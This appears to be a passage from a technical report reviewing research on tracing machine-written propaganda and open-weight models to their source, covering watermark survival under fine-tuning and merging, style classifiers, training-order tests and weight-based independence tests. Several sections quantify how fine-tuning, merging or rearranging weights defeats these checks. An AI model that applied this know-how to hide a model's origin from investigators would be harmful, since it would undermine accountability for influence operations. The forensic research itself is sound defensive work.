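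Some watermarks survive fine-tuning better than others. Bakshi and colleagues found that OpenStamp outlasted three rival marks during fine-tuning on web text, though all of them faded. *OpenMarkX* (2025) presents a method that trains the model and the detector together and prepares the mark for the changes that training on unmarked text would cause. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, its detector found 70% of texts at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 48% for the best alternative. After 1,500 steps the figures were 37% and 23%, so the method is an improvement, but its detector is still weak.

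Training the watermark in for longer also helps it survive fine-tuning. In an experiment on GPT-2, an old, small model, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the amount of watermarked training from about 40 million tokens to nine billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 84%, compared with 73% for the shorter training. They warn that longer training would be expensive for large models and that the benefit might not carry over to them.

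### Merging

Merging combines the skills of several models with little compute, and people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Merging a watermarked model with an unmarked one dilutes the watermark, because averaging their weights leaves roughly half the edit that created it. Scharff and colleagues tested GaussMark on Llama 3.1 8B at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection fell from about 89% to about 34% when they merged the marked model in equal parts with its unmarked original.

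Their remedy is to rehearse the merge during training. At each step, the training program creates a temporary blend of the marked model and the original,

$$\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

where θ stands for the weights of the model in training, θ₀ for those of the original, and α for a randomly chosen share between 0.1 and 1. The program then adjusts θ so that the blend produces watermarked text. Compared with a green list learned in the usual way, this raised detection after merging by up to 51 percentage points, and by 25 on average, for one common merging technique. Before any merging, the two kinds of mark were about equally easy to detect.

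Merging with the unmarked original is a harsh test, since a developer who cares about watermarking might never publish that version. Scharff and colleagues also tested merges that users are more likely to make. They fine-tuned the marked model into separate specialists in German, mathematics and French, then merged the specialists. With their method, a merge of the German and mathematics specialists had a stronger mark than either specialist alone, presumably because the two had lost different parts of it. In 93% of the settings they compared, the mark was weaker after a merge with the unmarked original than after a chain of more realistic merges with the same final share of the marked model. The merging figures of Gloaguen and colleagues are therefore probably close to a worst case.

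Fine-tuning remains the bigger obstacle. Fine-tuning a watermarked model for a specialist field reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in that field, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. Training the watermark to survive merging restores some of the lost detection, but only if the operator merges the model after fine-tuning it.

### Combining many weak results

Detection rates for single texts understate what an investigator could do with a large collection. Suppose an influence operation has published 100 articles, all written by a fine-tuned model in which the detector now finds the mark only 22% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. Any single result is weak evidence, but the detector should flag about 22 of the 100 articles, compared with about five if they were unmarked. The z formula works for articles as well as for words. With T = 100, γ = 0.05 and G = 22,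 it gives z ≈ 7.8, which is stronger evidence than the 90 green words provided.

This calculation assumes that all the articles come from the same model, that the results are independent, and that the false positive rate is 5% for articles of this kind. The last assumption could easily be wrong, because Bakshi and colleagues caution that OpenStamp's scores for unmarked text vary with the source of the text, so no single threshold gives the same false positive rate everywhere. If the true rate for rewritten news articles were 20%, 22 flags out of 100 would be about what unmarked articles produce. An accuser would have to test the detector on many unmarked articles of the same type, and another government would reasonably want to repeat the test. GaussMark has an advantage here because its false positive rate does not depend on who wrote the text.

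A network like CopyCop, with hundreds of websites, would supply plenty of text to check for a watermark. An intrusion leaves mostly commands and code, which are harder to mark because there are fewer ways to write them. Bakshi and colleagues tested two marked models on Python code at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found the learned green list in only 13% and 20% of samples from the two models, and GaussMark in 29% and 19%. OpenStamp did much better, at 92% and 84%, but the models had not been fine-tuned or otherwise modified.

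### What "unremovable" means

Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove their watermark without ruining the model. If those assumptions hold in practice, the result could solve the whole problem, so they are worth examining closely.

Let n be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, w* the original biases and Δ the noise, which has standard deviation ε. The published model has biases w* + Δ. An attacker sees this sum but not Δ. To remove the watermark, the attacker has to move the biases back toward w*. But with tens of thousands of biases, there are so many possible directions that any guess will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the correct one. The attacker can therefore make progress only through enormous changes to the biases.

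Adding the mark moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. Christ and colleagues prove that removing it requires moving them about εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 70 times as far, ignoring constant factors. They measure the loss of quality by the distance from the original biases, so they count a change this large as ruining the model. They also show that if the mark remains in a model's biases, it can be detected in the model's text.

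The proof relies on the following assumptions:

- The attacker knows little about the original. After seeing the marked model, the attacker's best guess about the original biases is the marked biases themselves, with errors that follow a normal distribution.
- For detection from text, the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue informally that wider changes would not help, but leave the proof to future work.
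- The text is long and varied enough, with many different tokens and several plausible choices at many positions.

The first assumption fails if the original is public or if the attacker can train a comparable model. Christ and colleagues accept that no watermark could withstand an attacker with that ability, and they cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that a strong enough attacker can remove any watermark from a language model. A developer can only hope to make removal difficult.

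Ordinary fine-tuning is inexpensive and also breaks the theorem's assumptions. It changes many layers and draws on a large body of human writing, which contains information about unmarked language that the theoretical attacker lacks. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text reduced detection of this mark from 98% to 24% and made the model's output slightly more fluent. This result does not contradict the theorem, but it means the theorem offers little protection against fine-tuning, which hobbyists do every day.

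Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add them for the watermark. The added biases would be easy to spot and disable, so the researchers do not regard the watermark as durable on current models, despite its good results under merging.

Christ and colleagues tested their mark on two OPT models, which Meta had released with open weights. When they added more random noise of the same size as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% at the stronger settings. Adding enough noise to bring detection down to 50% also reduced the quality score to zero out of 100. But random noise is a crude way to modify a model, so these results are little evidence of how the mark would hold up under fine-tuning. The text guarantee is also weak for short passages. With ε = 0.3, it rules nothing out until a passage contains about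 125 different tokens, and most of the responses in their experiments contained fewer than 100 different tokens, though they were about 300 tokens long.

### What developers report

This matters in practice only if developers mark their models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods, among which they count watermarks, in developers' documentation. They surveyed ten leading language models released in 2025, the most downloaded one from each of ten organisations. These included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also surveyed image and video models, such as Stable Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, that other researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes.

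Casper and colleagues stress that a method's absence from the documentation does not prove the developer didn't use it. Developers may have left such methods out of their models, used them without mentioning it, or found that none worked well enough. The survey also looked only for measures described as improving safety, so it could have missed a watermark a company added to enforce its licence.

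A developer might keep a watermark secret so that users don't know what to look for. A secret watermark could help an investigator whom the developer trusted, but a rival government could not verify a reported match unless it could test the detector itself. None of the models that Casper and colleagues surveyed has a documented watermark, so for now an investigator with text from a self-hosted copy of one has to rely on unintended patterns in the model's writing. Bakshi and colleagues have released watermarked versions of four popular models along with their code, but anyone can still download the unmarked originals.

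## Recognising a fine-tuned model from its outputs

Unintended patterns in a language model's writing are often enough to identify it, as long as nobody has retrained it. Fine-tuning can remove these patterns while leaving the model easy to recognise for anyone who can send it prompts, but investigators usually have only the text it produced.

### How classifiers tell models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier for four small open-weight models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, did almost as well.

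To find out which features mattered, they removed one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on what remained.

| What remained of the answers | Five chat models | Four small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists | 73.1% | 77.7% |
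| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% | 25% |

Word choice alone reveals a lot about which model wrote a text. A much simpler classifier, based only on the frequency of words and word pairs, still reached 85.5% accuracy on the five chat models. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "based on" and "according to".

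Some of these are habits of answering questions, and an operator who publishes news articles will probably delete an opening "Certainly!". The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy, but the classifiers did not depend on such openings or on formatting. When Sun and colleagues told the small models to write plain text, accuracy was still 91.4%, and when they limited answers to 100 words, it was 93.0%. Accuracy levelled off once the classifier had 256 tokens, or about 200 words, so short texts are less of a problem for this method than one might expect.

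The results for paraphrases and translations are of limited use to investigators. Sun and colleagues trained each classifier on text that the same tool had rewritten in the same way as the test text. An investigator rarely knows which tool rewrote a suspicious text, or whether a person edited it afterwards, and so can't train a matching classifier. Rewritten news stories like CopyCop's pose a further problem, because most of the content comes from the original article, which leaves fewer features of the model's output to examine.

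Other experiments give mixed results. *kNNProxy* (2026) presents a method that was on average 84% accurate at identifying which of four older models had written a text, and most of its mistakes came from confusing Claude with Llama 2 or PaLM 2. Recent results cited in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) suggest that attribution that works in one language does not always work in another, which would matter for an influence network that publishes in several. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) is a dataset for testing this, with text in six languages from five recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss. However, its documents average 59,000 words, the length of a short novel.

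Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on every model but one and then gave it the omitted model's answers. This mirrors the case of a private derivative, which is always missing from the classifier's list of candidates. When Grok was omitted, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

### What fine-tuning does to a model's style

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. Before fine-tuning, a classifier could tell the two models' answers apart with 96.5% accuracy. Afterwards, a second classifier, trained on answers from the fine-tuned models, reached only 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. An investigator would face a harder task, with only samples from the original models to train on.

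They also ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, whereas the earlier experiment had made two models with different bases nearly indistinguishable. In these experiments, style depended much more on the last training data than on the base model.

This can mislead an investigator as well as leave them without an answer. Developers often fine-tune models on text from other models, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the new model can inherit the source model's habits. An operator's fine-tuned Llama model might therefore write like ChatGPT. If an investigator asked OpenAI to search its logs for the text, the company would find nothing, and the investigator would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had deleted the record or never had one.

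Fine-tuning on human writing can make it hard to tell that a model wrote the text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. They first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro detailed instructions and sample passages. Then they fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author.

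Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the results through two commercial AI-text detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from the models that had only instructions, but 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. They attribute the drop to the loss of typical AI quirks such as clichés, and believe that fine-tuning removed these quirks rather than hiding them. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author.

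The drop is too large to be chance, but the exact figure is uncertain. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, and 3% is one passage in 30, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. Literary fiction is also very different from a chat assistant's usual style, and fine-tuning on news articles might change a model's style less. The detectors may also have improved since.

The study tested whether detectors could recognise AI text, not whether they could identify the model that wrote it. But text that a detector classifies as human is unlikely to keep many of the stylistic features that a classifier would use to identify the model. Although GPT-4o is a hosted model, an operator who fine-tuned an open-weight model could expect a similar change in style.

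### Comparing a suspect model with its possible parent

A model that writes in a new style may still make many of the same small choices as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this idea. The tester has to be able to send prompts to the suspect model but does not need its weights. The test has four steps:

1. Write many short, unfinished sentences with several plausible continuations, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
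2. Give every sentence to the suspect model, to the candidate parent and to several control models. The controls should have similar abilities to the candidate but must not be ancestors of the suspect. Record the next token that each model picks.
3. For the candidate and for each control, work out the share of sentences on which it picks the same token as the suspect.
4. Check whether the candidate's share is higher than every control's by more than chance would explain.

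The controls are necessary because any two competent models will often continue a sentence in the same way. No fixed level of agreement proves that one model descends from another, so the test is whether the agreement is unusually high.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 sentences, the suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 520, with the closest control on 410 and with two other controls on fewer. To compare the candidate with the closest control, the tester calculates

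$$z = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_c}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}} = \frac{0.52 - 0.41}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.465 \times 0.535 / 1000}} \approx 4.9$$

where μ_f and μ_c are the two shares, μ̄ is their average and T is the number of sentences. If the candidate and the control really agreed with the suspect equally often, a gap this large would arise less than once in a million tries. The candidate beats the other two controls by even more, so the tester concludes that the suspect descends from it. A standard correction for making several comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from random sampling at 5% or less.

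If heavier fine-tuning had instead reduced the agreement with the parent to 435 sentences, z would be only about 1.1. That would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so the test would be inconclusive. With 3,000 sentences and the same shares, z would be about 2.0 and the candidate would pass. Extra prompts can therefore make up for some fine-tuning, as long as the suspect remains at least slightly closer to its parent than to any control.

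Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than about four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found the parent of 80–90% of the derivatives (its recall). They got similar results with only 500 prompts when they chose them more carefully.

These figures would probably be worse in an investigation. In one of the two collections, every model tested was derived from one of the candidates, so the test could not have wrongly matched an unrelated model. The test also depends heavily on good controls. With only four chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in that collection and below 10% in the other, which was more varied. Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision, because the test then picks up faint similarities between models that merely had similar training.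 Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model specifically to defeat the test.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) gives an example of a false match. Two models in EleutherAI's Pythia research family were trained separately on almost the same data, one of them on a version with duplicates removed. Neither descends from the other, yet they picked the same token 79.8% of the time. One of them agreed with its own fine-tuned derivative only 77.1% of the time, and with the closest control 64.5% of the time. The test would have identified the two independent models as parent and child with great confidence.

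A better control would have prevented this mistake, but only if the tester knew that such a model existed. This is a serious weakness in disputes between governments, because many developers train on overlapping web text, and a state accused of using a particular model could reasonably object that a similar one was responsible.

### Using the order of the training data

Random events during training can also distinguish models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suzuki and colleagues in which models developed recognisable habits of their own even after training on identical data. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the random order in which a model sees its training examples.

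Developers normally shuffle the training data. A model retains slightly more of the examples from late in training than of those from early on, because later learning partly overwrites earlier learning. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which new writing covers traces of the old. A derivative inherits the pattern, so the order of the base model's training data works as a hidden signature that nobody had to add.

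When the tester can query the suspect model, the test measures how probable the suspect finds each passage in a sample of the base model's training data. It then calculates the rank correlation

$$\phi = \rho\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

where x_i is a passage and t_i is its position in the training order. Dividing by the probability under an unrelated reference model allows for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. If the suspect has nothing to do with the base model, φ should be close to zero, even if both models trained on exactly the same passages. The shuffle was random, so an independent model has no way to reflect it.

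This avoids the false match between the two Pythia models. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested both against the training order of the one trained on data without duplicates. For that model, a correlation as strong as the observed one would occur by chance about once in 10²² tries. For the other model, it would occur 15% of the time, which is no evidence of a link. The method also exposed an apparent labelling mistake in another Pythia model, which closely matched the training order of a dataset other than the one listed in its documentation.

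The method also worked on most derivatives. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing a correlation this strong was at most about one in 100 million.

However, the signal is weak, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs very many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that about 64 million tokens, or roughly 50 million words, are typically enough for a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. For a small hosted model, this would have cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. Ideally, the tester has access to the suspect model's probabilities, but can otherwise estimate them from ordinary text answers.

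### When only the text is available

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to detect the training order in text alone, without access to the model that generated it. Their two methods need very different amounts of text.

One method searches the text for short phrases that also occur in the training data, and checks whether more of the matches come from late in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues say it needs several hundred thousand tokens, but with an unmodified Pythia model the median result passed the usual 5% significance threshold only at 1.28 million tokens, or about a million words. After they trained the model for another 10% of its previous steps, the method needed 19.2 million tokens. They consider it infeasible for short texts such as social media posts, though it might help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a given model.

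The other method needs only a few hundred words of text, but it takes the developer much more work. The developer goes back to a copy of the model saved late in training and repeats the rest of the training several times, each time with the data in a new order. If the suspicious text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies.

With a tiny model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried a version of the method on OLMo 2 7B, a more realistic model, using 640 tokens. Chance would produce the median result about once in 700 tries, but the results varied widely, and at least a quarter missed the 5% significance threshold. The team had only two reshuffled copies for comparison, and more would probably make the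 results steadier.

The experiment did not include fine-tuning OLMo 2. Fine-tuning the tiny model on as few as 5,000 short stories, 1% of the number in its original training data, made the method fail even with 32,000 tokens of text. It is unclear what this implies for larger models. For OLMo 2, 1% of the training data is about 50 billion tokens, far more than most people use for fine-tuning. But if the absolute amount of data matters more than the proportion, ordinary fine-tuning could be enough to make the method fail.

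### Who has the training record

All of these training-order tests require at least a sample of the training data in its original order. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published their ordered data, but developers of other open-weight models often keep theirs private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest copyright claims and competition as reasons. If CopyCop did use Llama 3, Meta could run the tests internally, but an outside investigator would have to ask Meta to run them. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that developers could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

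A rival government would also need to know that the record was genuine, because a dishonest developer could query a suspect model, see which passages it assigned the highest probability, and write a false training order to match. The developer would therefore have to publish the record, or deposit a tamper-proof copy, before the dispute began. If the record is genuine, the test has a great advantage over style classifiers in a dispute between states, because anyone can calculate the risk of a false match without trusting the accuser's choice of control models.

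### What an investigator can use

The table compares what each method requires. The word counts assume about three-quarters of a word per token.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Amount of text or queries | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | None | About 200 words | Samples from every candidate, including the operator's version |
| Agreement with the parent and controls | Yes | 500–3,000 short prompts | The candidate parent and suitable controls |
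| Training order, with queries | Yes | Up to about 50 million words | The training record |
| Training order, from matching phrases | None | At least about a million words | The training record and a searchable index of it |
| Training order, from reshuffled copies | None | A few hundred words, if the model is unmodified | The training record, a late copy of the model and the means to retrain it |

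An investigator usually has articles or posts of a few hundred words each, which people may have edited and which may contain passages copied from elsewhere. A large network can supply a million words, but the investigator has to assume that they all came from one model. Sentences written by people can't create a false match in the training-order tests, because a person's writing doesn't depend on how a developer shuffled the training data. But they weaken the signal, so the investigator needs even more text, and they could change a style classifier's result.

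Access to the model is less common but possible. Kuditipudi and colleagues give the example of a company that secretly builds a public chatbot on someone else's model. A covert operation might similarly run social media accounts that reply to strangers, and an investigator could try sending them test prompts. But the operator's hidden instructions would influence every reply, and an account would probably stop answering if it suddenly received 3,000 unfinished sentences.

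### Light and heavy fine-tuning

Even modest fine-tuning can stop a model's writing from resembling that of its base. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only one author's books, and its prose then passed as human on two detectors.

A fine-tuned model usually still behaves more like its parent than like other models. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues on two collections of models, the parent agreed with the derivative more often than any other model did in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. The derivatives were popular models that people had fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, with no known attempt to hide their origin. Investigators who could query such a model would have a good chance of identifying its parent, although they would need to rule out close relatives.

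Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive fine-tuning on large and varied data may reduce a model's similarity to its base until their test misses it. Traces of the order in which the base model saw its training data can last longer. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model halfway through its training with the same model 70,000 steps later, after twice as much training. The data order from the first half was still unmistakable in the later model's probabilities, though smaller models retained it less well.

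The test did largely fail to identify three fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion parameters. All three had also become much worse at predicting the kind of text in their original training data, which Kuditipudi and colleagues regard as the trade-off for evading the test. An operator might accept that trade-off, because someone who wants a model only for writing political articles in one language loses little if it can no longer do anything else.

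No method described here has reliably identified the base of a heavily fine-tuned model from text alone, given the few hundred words an investigator is likely to have. If somebody seizes the operator's files, the investigator can send the model as many prompts as the tests require without the operator noticing, and can compare its weights directly with those of known base models.

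## Testing whether a seized model descends from a known base model

Investigators sometimes obtain the model itself, for example from a seized server or a directory the operator left open to the internet. Comparing its weights with those of public base models can show whether it descends from one of them, even after fine-tuning that would make its writing unrecognisable. For some of these tests, the risk of a false match is known in advance.

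### Why descent leaves traces

Before training begins, software sets a model's weights to random numbers. A large model can do the same job with its internal parts arranged in countless ways, and the starting numbers largely determine which arrangement training produces. Two models trained on the same data from different starting numbers therefore have weights that look unrelated.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, scored 0.9998 against its parent. A heavily quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

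*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why the traces last. Some changes to a model's weights, such as renumbering its internal parts, don't affect its output. Training pushes the weights only in directions that do affect the output, so the original arrangement, set at random before training, stays roughly the same. This argument holds exactly only under idealised conditions, which the popular training algorithm AdamW does not quite meet. Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong traces in models that developers had trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

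### A test of independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn the question of descent into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the investigator tries to reject, is that the two models are independent, meaning they started from separately drawn random numbers. Models can be independent in this sense even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's output.

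To reject the hypothesis that two models are independent, an investigator has to know how similar independent models might look by chance. Retraining the base model a hundred times with new random seeds would show this, but it would take an enormous amount of compute. Zhu and colleagues found a substitute that needs much less.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components with their own weights. Their order is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the units and moves their connections with them, the model behaves exactly as before. The random starting numbers favour no particular order, and standard training treats all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce the shuffled version as the real one. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. The test then has five steps:

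1. Choose a similarity statistic φ. A simple one is minus the distance between the two models' weights, added up over the layers, so that a higher score means greater similarity.
2. Calculate φ for the base model and the seized model.
3. Make T copies of the base model, each with its units in a new random order, and calculate φ between each copy and the seized model.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real base model. Call this number k.
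5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{T + 1}$$

If the seized model is independent of the base model, the real base model is one of T + 1 interchangeable versions, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top k + 1 is therefore p = (k + 1)/(T + 1). With T = 99 and no copy scoring as high, p = 0.01. If 30 copies had scored at least as high, p would be 0.31, which is no evidence of a link.

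If the seized model descends from the base model, each of its units still resembles the base model's unit in the same position. Shuffling the units destroys this resemblance, so the real base model scores higher than all the shuffled copies.

The proof depends on how the developer trained the base model, but not on anything the operator did. An operator who tampers with a model can therefore make the test miss a real link, but cannot make it falsely link the model to an unrelated base model more often than the p-value allows.

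With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take about a million copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore also developed a faster version, which pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs line up in the same order. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, so a standard formula gives the probability of each degree of agreement arising by chance. The investigator can then combine the results from all the layers.

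### What the test found

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Of these pairs, 69 were related. The faster version linked all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸). The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2. The test still clearly linked the two, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

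Comparing outputs would have misled an investigator about some of these models. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its next-word predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

Zhu and colleagues also checked for the kind of false match that Kuditipudi and colleagues found when they compared the outputs of the two Pythia models. They trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four tests at four stages of training, one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. They stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a modern model's training, but longer training on the same data should not create a link between separate random starting points.

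### Rearranged models and copied parts

The test can fail if an operator reorders the seized model's units after fine-tuning, because the model behaves as before but its units no longer line up with its parent's. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for these cases. In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, the "gate" and "up" weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders one set apparently has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by their gate results and once by their up results. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, whatever order the units are in.

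This version has no proven false positive rate. But across 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. For every related pair, the result was again too small to represent.

Zhu and colleagues also took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced the block of hidden units in each of its 32 layers, one layer at a time, with a block trained from scratch to imitate the original. Every replacement still matched Llama 2, and the largest p-value was about 10⁻²⁶. They did not replace all 32 blocks at once.

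The same method can show which parts of a model someone copied. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other showed that the smaller model kept 28 of the larger model's 32 layers, leaving out layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. Zhu and colleagues used their original pairing test to compare Mistral 7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model of a different design that reuses some of Mistral's layers. In the first layer, the attention weights clearly came from Mistral, while the gate and up weights showed no link. An investigator could use such comparisons to find pieces of a known model inside an unfamiliar one.

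### Other weight fingerprints

Researchers have proposed many other ways to compare models. Zhang and Goldstein tested their method, MDIR, against several others on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for this task.

| Method | What the investigator compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | The models' internal activity when they read the same text | 89.2% | 63.4% |
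| HuRef | Products of weight matrices that simple rearrangements leave unchanged | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Layer profiles | How widely the weights vary in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | The tables that turn tokens into numbers, and then other weights | 100% | 100% |

MDIR looks for the rotation that best lines up one model's token table with the other's. If the models are related, the best rotation is close to a simple renumbering of the columns. The limit on the p-value is approximately

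$$p \le n! \cdot e^{-c^2/2}$$

where n is the number of columns and c measures how closely the rotation resembles a renumbering, with a maximum of n. The factor n! allows for all the possible renumberings. For a model with 896 columns, c has to exceed about 102 before the result means anything.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this on such a model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, by giving it a new vocabulary and a blank token table and then training it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was only 94.5 and the test showed no link. After 3.3 billion, c was 180 and p was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Training had restored the token table to nearly its old arrangement because the rest of the model still used that arrangement.

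A method that scores well on benchmarks may still fail when a model has been tampered with. Zhu and colleagues rearranged Llama 2 without changing its output, then compared it with the original. HuRef's three similarity scores were all around 0.1, about the same as for unrelated models, but the second of Zhu and colleagues' own tests still linked the two.

Methods that examine what a model has learned can also produce false matches. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models' internal states point to when the models answer 250 factual prompts. Independent models trained on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. Correcting for vocabulary differences narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that existing fingerprints can fail to detect a model's ancestry after further training on very different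 text, such as computer code.

Weights-only methods avoid much of this. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, first subtract a pattern that training produces in all models of this kind, then compare what is left. In their benchmarks, every descendant scored higher than every independent or distilled model. The method also correctly identified three of ten public models as relatives of Llama 2 and the other seven as unrelated.

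### Reconstructing family trees

A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Zhu and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings with a common ancestor, and Zhang and Goldstein's cannot determine which model in a family descends from which either. This hardly matters if the developer trained the known model from scratch, because a seized model related to it is almost certainly its descendant. But a seized model that matches Vicuna, which is itself derived from Llama 2, might descend from Vicuna or directly from Llama 2.

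Knowing whether a seized model descends from a particular fine-tuned variant or directly from the original could help investigators, because far fewer people are likely to have downloaded the variant. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove safeguards, and Recorded Future thought that CopyCop used an uncensored variant of Llama 3.

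Horwitz and colleagues developed methods for tracing a model's ancestry in two papers, *On the Origin of Llamas* (2024) and *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025). Bin Adil and Aamir explain that the methods use distances between weights to identify close relatives, and assumptions about how model families grow to identify the parent. Developers' own records are a poor substitute. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent, and they had to fill in missing entries in their own data by hand.

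Some related base models are too similar to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when, for example, a fine-tuned model matches versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B equally well.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

A public dispute in 2025 showed how a lineage claim can go wrong even when everyone has the weights. On 30 June Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5 14B, a model made by its Chinese rival Alibaba. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, alleging upcycling, which means using a smaller model's weights as the starting point for a larger one.

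One comparison of Pangu and Qwen measured how widely the weights vary in each layer, separately for the four matrices in each model's attention mechanism. This gave four curves per model. With the curves on a common scale, the correlations between Pangu's and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

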